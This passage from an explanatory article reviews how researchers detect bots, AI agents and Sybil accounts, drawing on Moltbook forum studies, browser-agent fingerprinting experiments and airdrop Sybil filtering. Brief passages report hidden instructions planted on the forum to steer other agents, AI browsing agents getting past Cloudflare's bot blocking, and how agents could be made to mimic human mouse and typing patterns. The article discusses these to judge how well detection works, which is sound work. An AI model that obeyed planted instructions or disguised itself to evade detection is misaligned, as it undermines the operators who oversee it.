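| Account that acts at random moments, about once an hour | Any length, short ones most common | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Account that acts in bursts | Nine of 1, then one of 591 | 60 | 177 | 2.95 |
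| Script that runs hourly from 9:00 to 16:00 | Seven of 60, then one of 1,020 | 180 | 317 | 1.76 |

The random account is equally likely to act in any minute, whatever it did before, so its gaps follow an exponential distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution equals its average, so the coefficient is 1 however often the account acts. For the account that acts in bursts, nine gaps are 59 minutes below the average and one is 531 minutes above it. The variance is (9 × 59² + 531²) / 10 = 31,329, so the standard deviation is 177 minutes.

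The gaps in the third row might come from a person who makes ten trades in one sitting and then leaves the computer until the evening, or from a liquidation bot. If a fall in prices makes ten loans eligible for liquidation within nine minutes and nothing else happens for ten hours, the bot's coefficient is also 2.95. If its opportunities arrive one at a time and at random, its coefficient is about 1. In both cases, an event-driven bot scores like a human even without any disguise. The script in the last row always runs on schedule, but its long overnight pause raises its coefficient well above 1.

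A low score is more informative, since hardly anyone acts at exact four-hour intervals for a week. But it suggests only that a timer is involved, and a timer can trigger a plain script as well as a language model.

### A forum for AI agents

The largest test of this measure comes from Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps a language-model agent running on its owner's machine. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent to work through a list of tasks, such as reading the forum and perhaps posting. The owner can also tell the agent to post at any time.

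Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, expected heartbeat posts to be regular and prompted posts irregular. Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over fourteen days, but excluded comments from the calculation because an agent may reply whenever somebody mentions it, and because four accounts had written almost a third of the comments in the early data. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed to calculate a coefficient. Li classified the 15.3 percent of these accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8 percent above 1 as human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9 percent as mixed.

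"Autonomous" here means only that the agent kept to its schedule. Five posts also give only four gaps. An account that posted at random moments would have a true coefficient of variation of 1, but the figure calculated from four gaps would fall below 0.5 between 13 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. Some accounts with short histories are therefore probably in the autonomous group by chance.

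Li tested the method mainly by using a shutdown of the forum. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the forum's database was open to anyone, and the site went offline on 31 January. When it returned on 3 February, every agent's login had been reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected accounts with an attentive person behind them to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall.

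This evidence is weaker than it looks. Li calls the outage a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. The 36.9 percent is hard to reconcile with the 54.8 percent of classified accounts that were irregular. Li also gives the opposite account of who came back first, writing that heartbeat agents resumed before human operators did and reporting that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 percent before the shutdown to 47.9 percent in the days after it. The login reset affected heartbeat agents too. Li prepared the paper in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

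The outage can also distort the scores. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 60 normal gaps and one of 68 hours while the site was down, would have a coefficient of about 1.6, which would put it in the human-influenced group. Li removed gaps shorter than a second but describes no correction for the outage. The accounts that returned in the first hours had probably posted before the shutdown, so many of them may have looked irregular only because of the outage.

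Timing had almost no association with two other kinds of evidence. Li searched posts for promotional language, signs of a finished assignment and forced talk about being an AI, and checked the X accounts that owned the agents for signs such as having no followers or a machine-generated name. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 between timing and each of these. Li concludes that the signals capture separate aspects of human influence. That is possible, but neither of the other two supports the timing measure, and Li did not know who controlled any of the accounts.

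A separate analysis that grouped posts by meaning gave a better match, with irregular accounts concentrated in spam. One group consisted of 118 identical posts offering to trade upvotes, all from very irregular accounts. A person presumably wanted those posts to appear, but probably used a script to post so many copies.

### Irregular accounts that were plainly automated

A later study of the same forum, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), shows how far irregular timing can mislead. The researchers collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They calculated the coefficient for the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end, this time counting posts and comments together. Of these accounts, 99 scored 0.7 or more, which the study classed as irregular.

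Few of those accounts could have been people typing, because the typical gap between actions was under four minutes for nearly all of them, day after day. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, equivalent to about 80 actions a second. Of the 545,833 gaps in the sample, 26 percent were shorter than one second.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether the accounts behaved like the random one in the table, as agents might if they decided separately about each new post they saw. The gaps did not fit an exponential distribution. Far too many were close to zero, and the long pauses were too long. The largest difference between the observed and expected cumulative shares was 0.42, on a scale from 0 (a perfect fit) to 1 (the worst possible). Software that submits a batch of comments and then waits would produce this pattern.

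The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Li excluded the comments and sub-second gaps that dominate the later sample, and the 100 busiest accounts are not typical. But the later result removes the basis for treating a high coefficient as a sign of a person.

*Autoreflection* (2026), a study of early Moltbook posts, lists several reasons an ordinary agent may act off schedule: another user mentions it, it retries after the site limits its requests, its owner's laptop shuts down, or its owner runs out of paid model use. An agent may also wake on time and decide not to post. The schedule varies too. Li assumed at least four hours between visits, while the instructions that Zerhoudi and colleagues describe told agents to check in every 30 minutes.

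Text offers some help in telling a language model from a script, because a model can respond to what it has read. In one study of a forum for AI agents, comments shared just 3.2 percent of their vocabulary with the posts they answered, by one measure. Many of the automated accounts may have been sending stock phrases, which a script can do. A model can also write generic replies, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Most payments on a ledger carry no text.

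Moltbook's operators had better evidence, because agents fetched their instructions from the forum's own server. When firm rules such as posting limits changed, the agents' behavior changed at once. An operator could log which accounts fetch the instructions and check which ones behave differently after an edit. A person posting by hand would have no reason to fetch them, although an impostor could write a script that does.

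### People posing as agents

Detection research usually deals with software that passes for a person, but on Moltbook people also posed as software. According to Li, the forum claimed 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 human accounts operated them, and anyone who held an agent's access key could post under its name. A person could therefore write a message by hand and publish it as the agent's.

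People could also profit from posing as agents. News coverage of agents that discussed their own consciousness or founded a religion drove up a related crypto token by 1,800 percent. Li traced six of these popular themes to the first account that had posted each one. None of those accounts had clearly regular timing, and three had irregular timing. Irregular timing proves little, so this is weak evidence that people wrote the posts. The open database is stronger evidence, but only that people could have written them.

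*When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got past the forum's agents-only check, ran large spam campaigns and planted hidden instructions intended to steer other agents. The paper also explains that "human or agent?" can be the wrong question even for a real agent, because its owner writes the files that define its beliefs, personality and posting rules, some in great detail and some loosely. An agent might post every four hours without prompting and still only repeat opinions that its owner wrote in advance.

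Moltbook also required accounts to pass a challenge to show that they were AI. One account it suspended for failing, eudaemon_0, was almost certainly automated. It had published 6,224 comments in eleven days, including two of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. The forum later reinstated the account and marked it as verified. *Autoreflection* suggests that the agent's own security practice caused the failure. The account had recommended letting a separate helper with no access to passwords or keys read forum content, and an agent set up that way could not answer a challenge that arrives as forum content.

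*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another Moltbook study, did not verify that the accounts were non-human, so it limits its claims to text that reads as agent-like. Researchers who study wallets with "AI" in their names should be equally careful, since the owner may have chosen the name as advertising.

### What a website's operator can record

A website's operator can observe how a visitor moves through the pages. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. They ran seven browsing agents (AI agents that operate a web browser) on the site: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each completed 1,000 trials. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers.

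Mouse movement distinguished the agents from people most clearly. People moved the pointer across the page in a continuous path, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked. The agents also scrolled in sudden steps, unlike people. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into forms, and Claude normally filled a field in one go. The agents that pressed keys typed faster than a person can, with an average time between keystrokes of 1.4 milliseconds for Manus, 5.3 for Browser Use and 9.5 for Skyvern. People typed much more slowly and less evenly, and they often pressed the next key before releasing the last.

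The team trained a classifier to identify the agent or recognize a human. Using browser details alone, such as screen size and installed fonts, it reached an F1 score of only 0.82, partly because several agents ran in identical browsers. With typing, scrolling and mouse movement, it reached 0.999, and with all the data combined it made no errors on the test set.

Those scores come from tasks the classifier was trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the remaining one, the score for behavior alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. Scores on a real website, with its own layout and visitors, would probably be closer to these than to the perfect score.

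They also tried Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots on the same site. The tools fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself, and the other six agents completed the tasks. FP-Agent recognized all seven, but it was trained on those seven, so the comparison doesn't show that it would catch other agents.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with six agents, 30 people and three traditional web crawlers, which are programs that collect pages. They recorded each visitor's network connection and the timing of page requests, as well as behavior in the browser. They gave the classifier 30 trials of each agent and one session from each person.

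| Evidence used | Accuracy over all visitors | F1 score for recognizing people |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior in the browser | 100 percent | 1.00 |
| Timing of requests | 85.7 percent | 0.54 |
| Browser's request headers | 82.0 percent | 0.95 |
| Details of the encrypted connection | 76.7 percent | 0.97 |

The browser-behavior figure excludes the crawlers because they do not run the code that records that behavior. The sample included only 30 people, so even with a perfect score, the true error rate for people could be almost 10 percent. The human scores for headers and connections may be high partly because the classifier learned to recognize the researchers' laptop, which every participant used for privacy reasons. When the team removed the features most likely to identify a particular machine, the human score fell to 0.94 for headers and 0.84 for connections.

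A website that wants to act during a visit has to identify the visitor quickly. Using the combined evidence, Kang and colleagues reached an F1 score of only a little over 0.6 after three page requests, because visitors had not yet done much that the site could record. In FP-Agent, accuracy stopped improving after about one minute with all the evidence and about three minutes with behavior alone.

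Neither experiment included a fixed script that controls an ordinary browser, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to single out AI agents. Skyvern, for example, clicks and types through Playwright, a common tool for automating browsers, and a script that uses Playwright to buy the same item every Friday might leave much the same traces. The results distinguish people browsing by hand from software, and one agent product from another, but they don't show that a language model is choosing the actions. The site's operator also couldn't tell whether an agent's owner had asked for this particular purchase a minute ago or had given it a general goal last month.

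Neither study tested agents that were deliberately disguised as people, either. Wang and colleagues expect future agents to imitate people more closely. A developer could add curved pointer movements and uneven typing without changing the model.

### How much of this reaches a ledger

An exchange's website could collect the same evidence from its customers. Someone who has only the public ledger would lose most of it.

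| Evidence | Operator of a website or platform | Reader of a public ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | Available if the visitor uses the pages | Missing |
| Browser and connection details | Available | Missing |
| Timing | Precise to a fraction of a second | Precise to one block, about 12 seconds on Ethereum |
| Text written by the account | Available on forums and in messages | Usually missing |
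| Offers and cancelled orders | Available where the platform handles them | Usually missing |

Timing is the main evidence that carries over, but it was the worst at recognizing people in the web experiment. It is also less precise on Ethereum, where every transaction in a block has the same timestamp. The 0.012-second gaps that exposed Moltbook's busiest account would mostly be recorded as zero. Gaps of zero are still a sign of software, but they don't preserve the exact rhythm that might distinguish one program from another.

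The operator of an exchange website could connect the two kinds of evidence, since its logs may show which visit led to which transaction. It could then use mouse and typing records to label some accounts as hand-operated, which would give researchers another source of labels that don't depend on ledger behavior. Customers would have to accept that use of their data. The labels would also cover only accounts that trade through the site, and an agent with its own key can send transactions directly to the network.

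## Finding accounts run by one operator

Analysts can know that software runs an account without knowing how many other accounts its operator has. That number matters wherever a project counts accounts, because an operator with fifty of them can collect fifty airdrops, cast fifty votes or post fifty positive reviews of a registered AI agent. Nobody can guarantee that the accounts on an open ledger belong to different operators, so analysts can only look for signs that particular accounts share one. All of those signs can have innocent explanations.

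### Douceur's result

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the problem and explained why it has no general solution. The paper is about networks in which computers store copies of each other's files. Leaving copies with five strangers protects a file, unless all five are one computer using different names. Douceur calls a participant an entity and each name it uses an identity. He asks how an honest participant could check that two identities belong to different entities when it knows them only through messages.

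The assumptions favour the defender. Every message arrives within a fixed time, nobody can jam the network, and nobody has the computing power to break standard encryption. Even so, if no trusted authority vouches for identities, two strangers can prove directly that they are different only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, a checker could send each of them a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute and demand both answers within that minute. Douceur showed that such tests keep out false identities only under demanding conditions:

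- All participants have nearly equal resources. The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass the test, so an attacker with 50 times as much computing power can pass it 50 times.
- Everyone tests all identities at the same moment. Otherwise an attacker can pass under one name, then use the same computer to pass under the next, without limit.
- If participants also accept newcomers on the word of others, the number of vouchers required is larger than the number of attackers. If three vouchers are enough, three attackers working together can vouch for as many invented identities as they like.

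Vouching is also weaker when participants test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest participants and a newcomer needs ten of them to vouch for it. An attacker with one ordinary computer can pass ten participants' tests under one name, the next ten under another, and so on, until it has 100 accepted identities.

Douceur concludes that a large system cannot meet these conditions in practice, so it needs an authority. This may be a company that issues certificates or, less obviously, the body that allocates internet addresses. Without an authority, the system cannot guarantee that identities are distinct, but an analyst may still catch a particular operator who leaves traces.

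Airdrop rules show how the second condition fails on a ledger. In 2022, Hop Protocol, a service that moves tokens between ledgers, held an airdrop for accounts that had made at least two transfers worth $1,000 or more in total. This resembles one of Douceur's tests, with money as the scarce resource. But a transfer doesn't use the money up, so an operator can send it through one account, recover it minus fees, and send it through the next.

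The fees are the only real cost, and they were often lower than the reward. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, studied 150 groups of accounts that the public had reported to Hop as Sybils. The base reward was about 330 tokens, worth $43.66 at the launch price. An account that had moved at least $3,000 would receive three times that, or about $131, and more if it had started early. Hop excluded the reported accounts, but Luo and colleagues estimated that 104 of the groups would otherwise have made a profit after fees.

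### Sybil accounts without bots

Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, observe that some operators run all their accounts by hand. They call these people "manual bots", which blurs the distinction between humans and bots. They reason that someone working through thirty accounts will repeat the same few steps in each to save effort, so accounts run by hand can look as much alike as accounts run by a script.

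An automation detector could correctly classify all thirty of those accounts as human and still miss that one operator runs them all. It could also flag a trading bot whose owner has no other account and has deceived nobody. To find one operator behind several accounts, an analyst has to compare the accounts with each other, because each may look ordinary on its own.

Accounts run by one operator are Sybil accounts only if the operator passes them off as independent. A project's rules determine whether someone who openly keeps two accounts may collect two airdrops.

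### Following the money

A new account can't send a transaction until it holds some of the ledger's own currency to pay the fee, so another account usually has to fund it. Liu and Zhu describe two basic funding patterns. In a star, one account sends money directly to all the others. In a chain, the operator funds the first account, uses it to qualify for an airdrop, and passes what is left to the second, which does the same. Operators also combine the two, for example by funding ten accounts from one and starting a chain from each. Some collect the remaining money at the end, while others leave it in place so the accounts look ordinary.

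Neither a shared funder nor similar behavior is convincing alone. An exchange's payout wallet sends money to thousands of strangers, which makes a perfect star. Many strangers also follow the same online tutorial and so use a service in the same order. Liu and Zhu therefore require both signs, in four steps:

1. Draw a graph in which accounts are points and transfers are arrows, leaving out contracts and the known accounts of exchanges.
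2. List the order in which each account used the service's functions, and measure how similar the lists are.
3. Group the accounts with similar lists.
4. Search each group for chains and stars, including ones that run through an intermediary account.

One method measures the similarity of two accounts' action lists by the share of ordered pairs they have in common. Suppose one account sent tokens, converted some and then added liquidity (lent tokens to the service for others to trade against). Its list has three ordered pairs: send–convert, send–add and convert–add. A second account did the same and then staked tokens (locked them up for a reward), giving six pairs. The accounts share three of the six distinct pairs, so their similarity is 0.5. Inserting an extra step lowers the score but doesn't reduce it to zero.

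One star that Liu and Zhu found, on the Ethereum-based ledger Optimism, had about twenty accounts. At least five of these made transfers of 0.9942, 0.9995, 0.9982 and 0.9982 tokens, in the same order. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for that. But Liu and Zhu had no verified list of Sybil accounts and gave examples instead of measuring precision or recall, so their study doesn't show how often the method is right.

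*ZAPs* (Akshay SP, Gurukiran S and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure used by Zeru Finance, a company that helps projects distribute rewards. The company groups wallets by the account that first sent them money. It discards funders with very many recipients, since these are probably exchanges or bridges (services such as Hop). Within each remaining group, it calculates the coefficient of variation across wallets for features such as how often they transact and how much they send.

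If three wallets send 98, 100 and 102 dollars on average, the standard deviation is 1.6 dollars and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.016. If they send 20, 100 and 480 dollars, the coefficient is about 1. A low coefficient means the wallets are more alike than three independent users would probably be.

In a trial on 500 wallets, the procedure discarded 39 funders and found 32 groups containing 97 wallets. Seventeen of the groups were pairs, which might just be one person with two wallets. One pair had received and passed on about 191 million dollars, and Akshay SP and colleagues thought it more likely belonged to an exchange than to an airdrop farmer (someone who uses a service mainly to collect its airdrop). Only nine groups passed a further check on the funder. The trial had no list of true operators, so it does not show how many of the 32 groups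 were correct.

Luo and colleagues measured how often these patterns appeared in the 150 reported Hop groups. In 83 groups, a single account had funded more than 80 percent of the other members, and in 61 of those it had funded all of them. In 46 groups, more than 80 percent of the accounts had sent money to the same receiver. In 74, more than half of the accounts had taken part in a run of transfers that were within 30 minutes of each other and differed in value by no more than 1 percent.

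Those figures probably overstate how often Sybil groups leave a visible trail. The sample includes only groups that people noticed and reported, and shared funding is one of the easiest signs to notice.

Analysts have to ignore star-shaped transfer patterns around exchanges to avoid accusing ordinary customers, so an operator who withdraws money from an exchange separately to each new account may go undetected. Later deposits could still link the accounts. Exchanges generally give each customer their own deposit address, so two accounts that pay into the same one probably belong to the same customer. *Retrospective Analysis* cites Victor's rules for linking Ethereum accounts through reused deposit addresses, joint participation in airdrops and permissions to spend tokens.

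*Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026), a study of funding networks on Solana, treats each linked group as a candidate, "not a verified person, business or criminal organization", because strangers can be linked through a service they all use. It also warns that a graph drawn afterwards may contain links that nobody could have seen in time. In the Starknet airdrop, for example, one person used 1,361 wallets to claim about 1.4 million tokens, worth some 3 million dollars, and gathered them in a single wallet, according to Rinecker's *Linea Updates Sybil List After Reviewing Appeals, Removes 3.5K False Positives*. This made the connection obvious, but only after Starknet had distributed the tokens.

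### Comparing life cycles: the Binance study

Someone who prepares two hundred accounts for one event usually creates them shortly beforehand, gives each a little money for fees, uses them to take part, and then abandons them. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, trained a classifier to recognize this life cycle. Three of the five researchers worked for Binance, a large centralized exchange. Their data covered 193,701 accounts from Binance's distribution of a non-transferable token to customers who had passed its identity check. Of these, 23,240 (12 percent) were labeled as Sybils.

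The team recorded when each account first received money for fees, first sent a transaction, first joined a qualifying activity and was last active. An account that received its first money at 10:00, sent a transaction at 10:04 and joined the activity at 10:10 looks as if somebody prepared it for the event, whereas one that took eight months to do the same does not.

The team also measured the amounts sent and received by the account and by its neighbours up to two transfers away in each direction. This helps identify stars and chains of transfers without drawing a graph of the whole ledger. They described each account with 75 numbers in total and used LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, as the classifier.

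| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree, simpler features | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| LightGBM, simpler features | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Clustering method of Trusta, a detection company | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| LightGBM, life cycle and neighbours | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The full model scored above 0.9 on all four measures, including an F1 score of 0.93 and an AUC of 0.98. The two LightGBM rows use the same algorithm, so the improvement comes from the new features. An account's life cycle and neighbours evidently help a lot in predicting whether it had a Sybil label, but several properties of this dataset probably make the scores higher than they would be elsewhere.

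The labels began with clustering and manual analysis, so they have the same weakness as the hand-made labels for bots. The classifier may score well by relearning what made the analysts suspicious. Operators who had varied their accounts enough to escape the clustering would be labeled innocent, so catching them would lower the classifier's score.

Binance then took back the rewards from the suspected accounts and let their owners appeal. A Sybil label became final if the owner did not appeal or a reviewer rejected the appeal. Appeals should have removed some errors, since innocent customers had a reason to complain. But some innocent customers may not have noticed, or may have decided the reward was not worth the trouble, and so the wrong label became final. The process also did nothing to find Sybil accounts the first search had missed.

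The identity check probably made the two groups of accounts easier to tell apart than they would be in an airdrop open to anyone. To collect many of these tokens, an operator presumably needed many customer accounts that had passed the check, probably under other people's names. Someone who goes to that much trouble is likely to run accounts in bulk and leave clearer traces than a person with four wallets. The remaining accounts belonged to customers who had shown who they were.

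The team also removed accounts that had been active for more than a year (2.6 percent of the data) because Sybil operators usually abandon their accounts. That is generally reasonable, but it means the test doesn't cover operators who keep accounts active for years.

Some of the classifier's most important features were the dates on which an account first received money, first transacted and first joined an activity. If many Sybil accounts joined in the same week, the classifier could learn to flag accounts from that week, which would be useless for the next airdrop. The researchers acknowledge that the model relies on features specific to its dataset, and they suggest using clustering to make preliminary labels for a new dataset.

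### Comparing behavior when no money links the accounts

An operator who hides the funding trail may still run the same script on every account. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) tries to find such accounts with gzip, a common file-compression program. Gzip replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to its earlier appearance, so a file containing two similar account histories should compress to little more than the size of one compressed alone.

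They first turned each account's history into text. Every transaction became a kind of word recording the time since the previous transaction, which function the account called, and how the resulting program ran, such as how many contracts called one another and whether anything failed. The similarity measure is the normalized compression distance, or NCD:

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

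Here x and y are the two histories, xy is x followed by y, and C is the compressed size in bytes. Suppose x compresses to 400 bytes and y to 500. If xy compresses to 560 bytes, the distance is (560 − 400) / 500 = 0.32, so the histories have a lot in common. If xy compresses to 880 bytes, the distance is 0.96, so they have almost nothing in common.

The ordinary users and Sybil accounts came from Hop's airdrop list and the arbitrage bots from Dune, the same sources as in Bartnicki and Chudziak's study of bot detection. They again deleted transactions with contracts that would reveal an account's class, this time about a quarter of the total. They drew 300 accounts from each of the three classes, gave each account the label of its nearest neighbour by NCD, and repeated this with ten different samples.

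This method classified 70 percent of accounts correctly, compared with 80 percent for a trained XGBoost model and 33 percent for guessing. It matched a more complicated neural network. Calculating the distances requires no labelled examples, which is useful when a new kind of Sybil script appears, but the 70 percent figure depends on labels for the neighbours.

Bartnicki and Chudziak think the method is better suited to finding more suspects once an analyst has one. On average, 75 percent of a Sybil account's ten nearest neighbours were also Sybil accounts, again compared with 33 percent by chance. They also report a top-10 recall of 0.92, which they take to mean that nearly all Sybil accounts had at least one other among their ten nearest neighbours. That would not be impressive, because a third of the sample were Sybil accounts, so ten accounts picked at random would include at least one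 about 98 percent of the time.

Behavior also changed over time. The researchers split each account's history in half and looked for other accounts whose early behavior resembled a given account's later behavior. Top-10 recall was 0.78, down from 0.93 when they compared later histories with each other. The share of Sybil accounts among the neighbours hardly changed, at 69 and 71 percent. Most Sybil accounts therefore still had plenty of others nearby, but about a fifth had none.

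In the last experiment, the researchers disguised the Sybil histories by shifting some of the time gaps, adding transactions like those of ordinary users, and swapping neighbouring transactions. With half of each history altered this way, the compression method still recognized 98 percent of the Sybil accounts, while XGBoost recognized 82 percent.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Both methods recognized every Sybil account when there was no noise, but they had made many mistakes in the main experiment, so this test must have been easier, possibly because the undisguised versions were available for comparison. In that case, the methods only had to match each disguised account to its original. Bartnicki and Chudziak invented the alterations themselves and warn that real operators may behave differently.

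A perfect score in these tests would not show that the method can identify an operator, because any Sybil account counts as a match, whoever runs it. Two farmers who bought the same script would look like one operator. The researchers have not tried the method on a second airdrop.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Comparing 900 accounts with each other takes 404,550 calculations, which took about 90 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, comparing 10,000 accounts with each other would take about three hours. Checking one suspect account against 6 million others would take about 22 minutes, so the method is practical for following up a lead.

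### How airdrops exclude accounts

Projects that distribute tokens must use this kind of evidence to make a decision about each account. LayerZero, a service for sending messages between ledgers, and Linea, an Ethereum-based ledger, did this on a large scale, both with help from the analytics company Nansen.

| | LayerZero, 2024 | Linea, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts considered | About 6 million | 1,297,203 |
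| Flagged at first | Over 2 million | 654,443 |
| Flagged after the project raised its threshold | 803,093 | 516,960 |
| Eligible after filtering | 1.28 million | 780,243 |

LayerZero's rules, published in *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024), covered single operators with tens, hundreds or thousands of accounts. They also covered anyone who had used certain applications popular with airdrop farmers, moved a worthless digital collectible between ledgers, or sent one cent back and forth. A curious person with one account could have done any of these last three things, so LayerZero was partly using the label "Sybil" for users it didn't want, regardless of how many accounts they had.

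LayerZero first gave Sybil operators two weeks to turn themselves in. Those who did would keep 15 percent of their tokens, and those it caught later would get nothing. In the model that Luo and colleagues use, an operator should confess if the chance of getting caught is at least 85 percent, because keeping quiet is then worth no more than 15 percent of the tokens on average. The same calculation applies to an innocent person who expects a false accusation. ForkLog reports that owners of more than 100,000 accounts came forward, but their confessions are not reliable evidence that they were all Sybil operators.

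After the deadline, LayerZero published a list made with Nansen and another company, Chaos Labs. According to crypto.news, LayerZero tightened its criteria to reduce false positives, which cut the list from more than 2 million accounts to 803,093. It then offered anyone who reported a Sybil account 10 percent of that account's tokens. Each report had to cover at least 20 accounts and clearly explain the method, and LayerZero's foundation had the final say.

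The bounty also brought in false reports. Some users accused reporters of knowingly making false claims and asked GitHub, which hosted the reports, to remove the reporters' accounts. The reporters could open new accounts and publish another list, which is another instance of the Sybil problem. Bryan Pellegrino, head of LayerZero Labs, proposed a deposit of 0.02 ether (about $60) for each report.

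Hop had run a similar program in 2022. shanefontaine (2023), *[HIP-30] HOP Airdrop Sybil Hunter Distribution* proposed giving reporters 25 percent of the almost 3.5 million tokens they had saved. According to DL News, one reporter said that someone with 35 accounts on a list had offered a bribe to delete it. Other projects later excluded accounts because they were on Hop's list. Liu and Zhu consider this inappropriate, especially for accounts run by hand, unless the accounts also show similar behavior and regular transfers.

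Pellegrino's final estimate was roughly 1 million Sybil accounts at LayerZero, according to The Defiant. The Block (2024) reports that 1.28 million accounts were eligible, which leaves more than 3 million that were neither eligible nor counted as Sybils. It also reports that daily messages on LayerZero fell by 90 percent as Sybil operators left. This suggests that farming had produced much of the traffic, although people with a single account also had less reason to stay.

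LayerZero handled appeals informally. While his team was still reviewing the reports, Pellegrino publicly asked for the strongest arguments against them and said the list was not final. Coinlive told readers to search the published reports for their address and submit an appeal form if they found it, but added that the form had reportedly closed.

According to Polk's *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection*, Nansen grouped accounts in Linea's airdrop by their links on the ledger, compared their behavior, and checked random groups by hand. The first pass flagged half of all accounts, even though their owners had already completed Linea's proof-of-humanity checks. Nansen assumed that most people have several wallets for ordinary reasons, so it raised the threshold to catch mainly large automated operations, typically with around 20 connected wallets. This cleared 137,483 accounts. Nansen says this favours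 precision over recall, but it keeps the details of its method private, so outsiders can't check how well it worked.

Users then had two weeks to appeal, according to a post on Linea's forum. Rinecker reports that in February 2025 Linea removed about 3,500 accounts from the list as false positives. That is 0.7 percent of the 516,960 flagged accounts. The true share of false positives is at least that high, because the count leaves out innocent owners who missed the deadline, did not bother to appeal or could not prove their case. Owners may find it hard to prove that somebody else controls a similar-looking account, especially without knowing how the analysts linked the two.

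A theft can also cause accounts to be wrongly grouped together, according to some victims of a January 2025 hack. Hackers had compromised AdsPower, a browser for managing many online accounts, and emptied its users' wallets. A complaint on Linea's forum, *Restoring Justice for Affected Linea Users After the AdsPower Hack*, argues that the thief's transfers linked the wallets to each other. According to the complaint, Linea then added 13,586 accounts to its blocklist and offered no appeal, although the wallets had passed both the proof-of-humanity checks and Nansen's analysis.

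Other forum members replied, with little sympathy, that people use AdsPower precisely because they run many accounts, and that the victims were Sybil operators whose farms had been robbed. One victim claimed to have only four wallets and to use the browser to reach them from home and work. The discussion doesn't settle who was right about any particular wallet. But the victims did identify a real weakness in tracing money, because a thief can give thousands of strangers a common receiver without their consent. Someone could also send small sums from a notorious account to a rival's wallets. Looking only at an account's first funder, as Zeru Finance does, would at least prevent the second trick from working on accounts that already exist.

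If flagged accounts are excluded, a wrongly flagged user loses the entire reward. Zeru Finance instead reduces rewards in steps. A suspicious account with only weak signs keeps its full reward, one with several strong signs loses about half, and one with extreme signs loses about 80 percent. Innocent users and real operators in the middle group both keep about half their reward. In the company's own simulation, the defences cut a spam bot's reward by 90 percent, but cut the reward of an operator who spread activity across many coordinated wallets by only 30 percent.

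## Judging how far a detection result can be trusted

Before a project cuts anyone's reward, it needs to know how likely a flag is to be right. That likelihood, the detector's precision, depends on how common bots are among the accounts examined, so the published figure may not hold elsewhere. The same detector can be right about seven flags in eight during its test but only one in ten for a customer whose accounts include a much smaller share of bots.

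### What a flag means when bots are rare

Niedermayer and colleagues did not publish a false-positive rate for their random forest, but its precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.77 imply a rate of about 12 percent. With 137 bots and 133 humans, the recall gives 0.77 × 137 = 105.5 correct flags, and the precision gives 105.5 / 0.87 = 121.3 flags in total. The other 15.8 flags fell on humans, and 15.8 / 133 = 0.1185.

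If someone runs the forest on 10,000 other accounts, its precision is bR / (bR + (1 − b)F), where b is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate.

| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3,850 | 593 | 87 percent |
| 5 percent | 385 | 1,126 | 25 percent |
| 1 percent | 77 | 1,173 | 6 percent |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row. At a base rate of 5 percent, there are 19 humans for every bot, so a 12 percent false-positive rate produces more false flags than correct ones. For nine in ten flags to be correct at that base rate, the forest would need a false-positive rate below 0.5 percent with no loss of recall.

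A flag still multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by R / F, which is 6.5 here, so odds of 1 to 19 become 6.5 to 19. The absence of a flag lowers the odds. In the 5 percent row, the forest leaves 115 bots and 8,374 humans unflagged, so only 1.4 percent of the unflagged accounts are bots.

These calculations assume that the labels were right, that the user keeps the same threshold, and that recall and the false-positive rate are the same for the new accounts as for the old ones. The last assumption is the most doubtful because the test accounts were unusually active, and a detector may score people who trade twice a month quite differently from people who trade all day. The small sample also makes the results uncertain. With recall held at 0.77, the ends of the published confidence interval for precision (0.77 and 0.97) imply false-positive rates of 24 percent and 2.5 percent. At a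 base rate of 5 percent, a flag would then be right 15 percent or 62 percent of the time, respectively.

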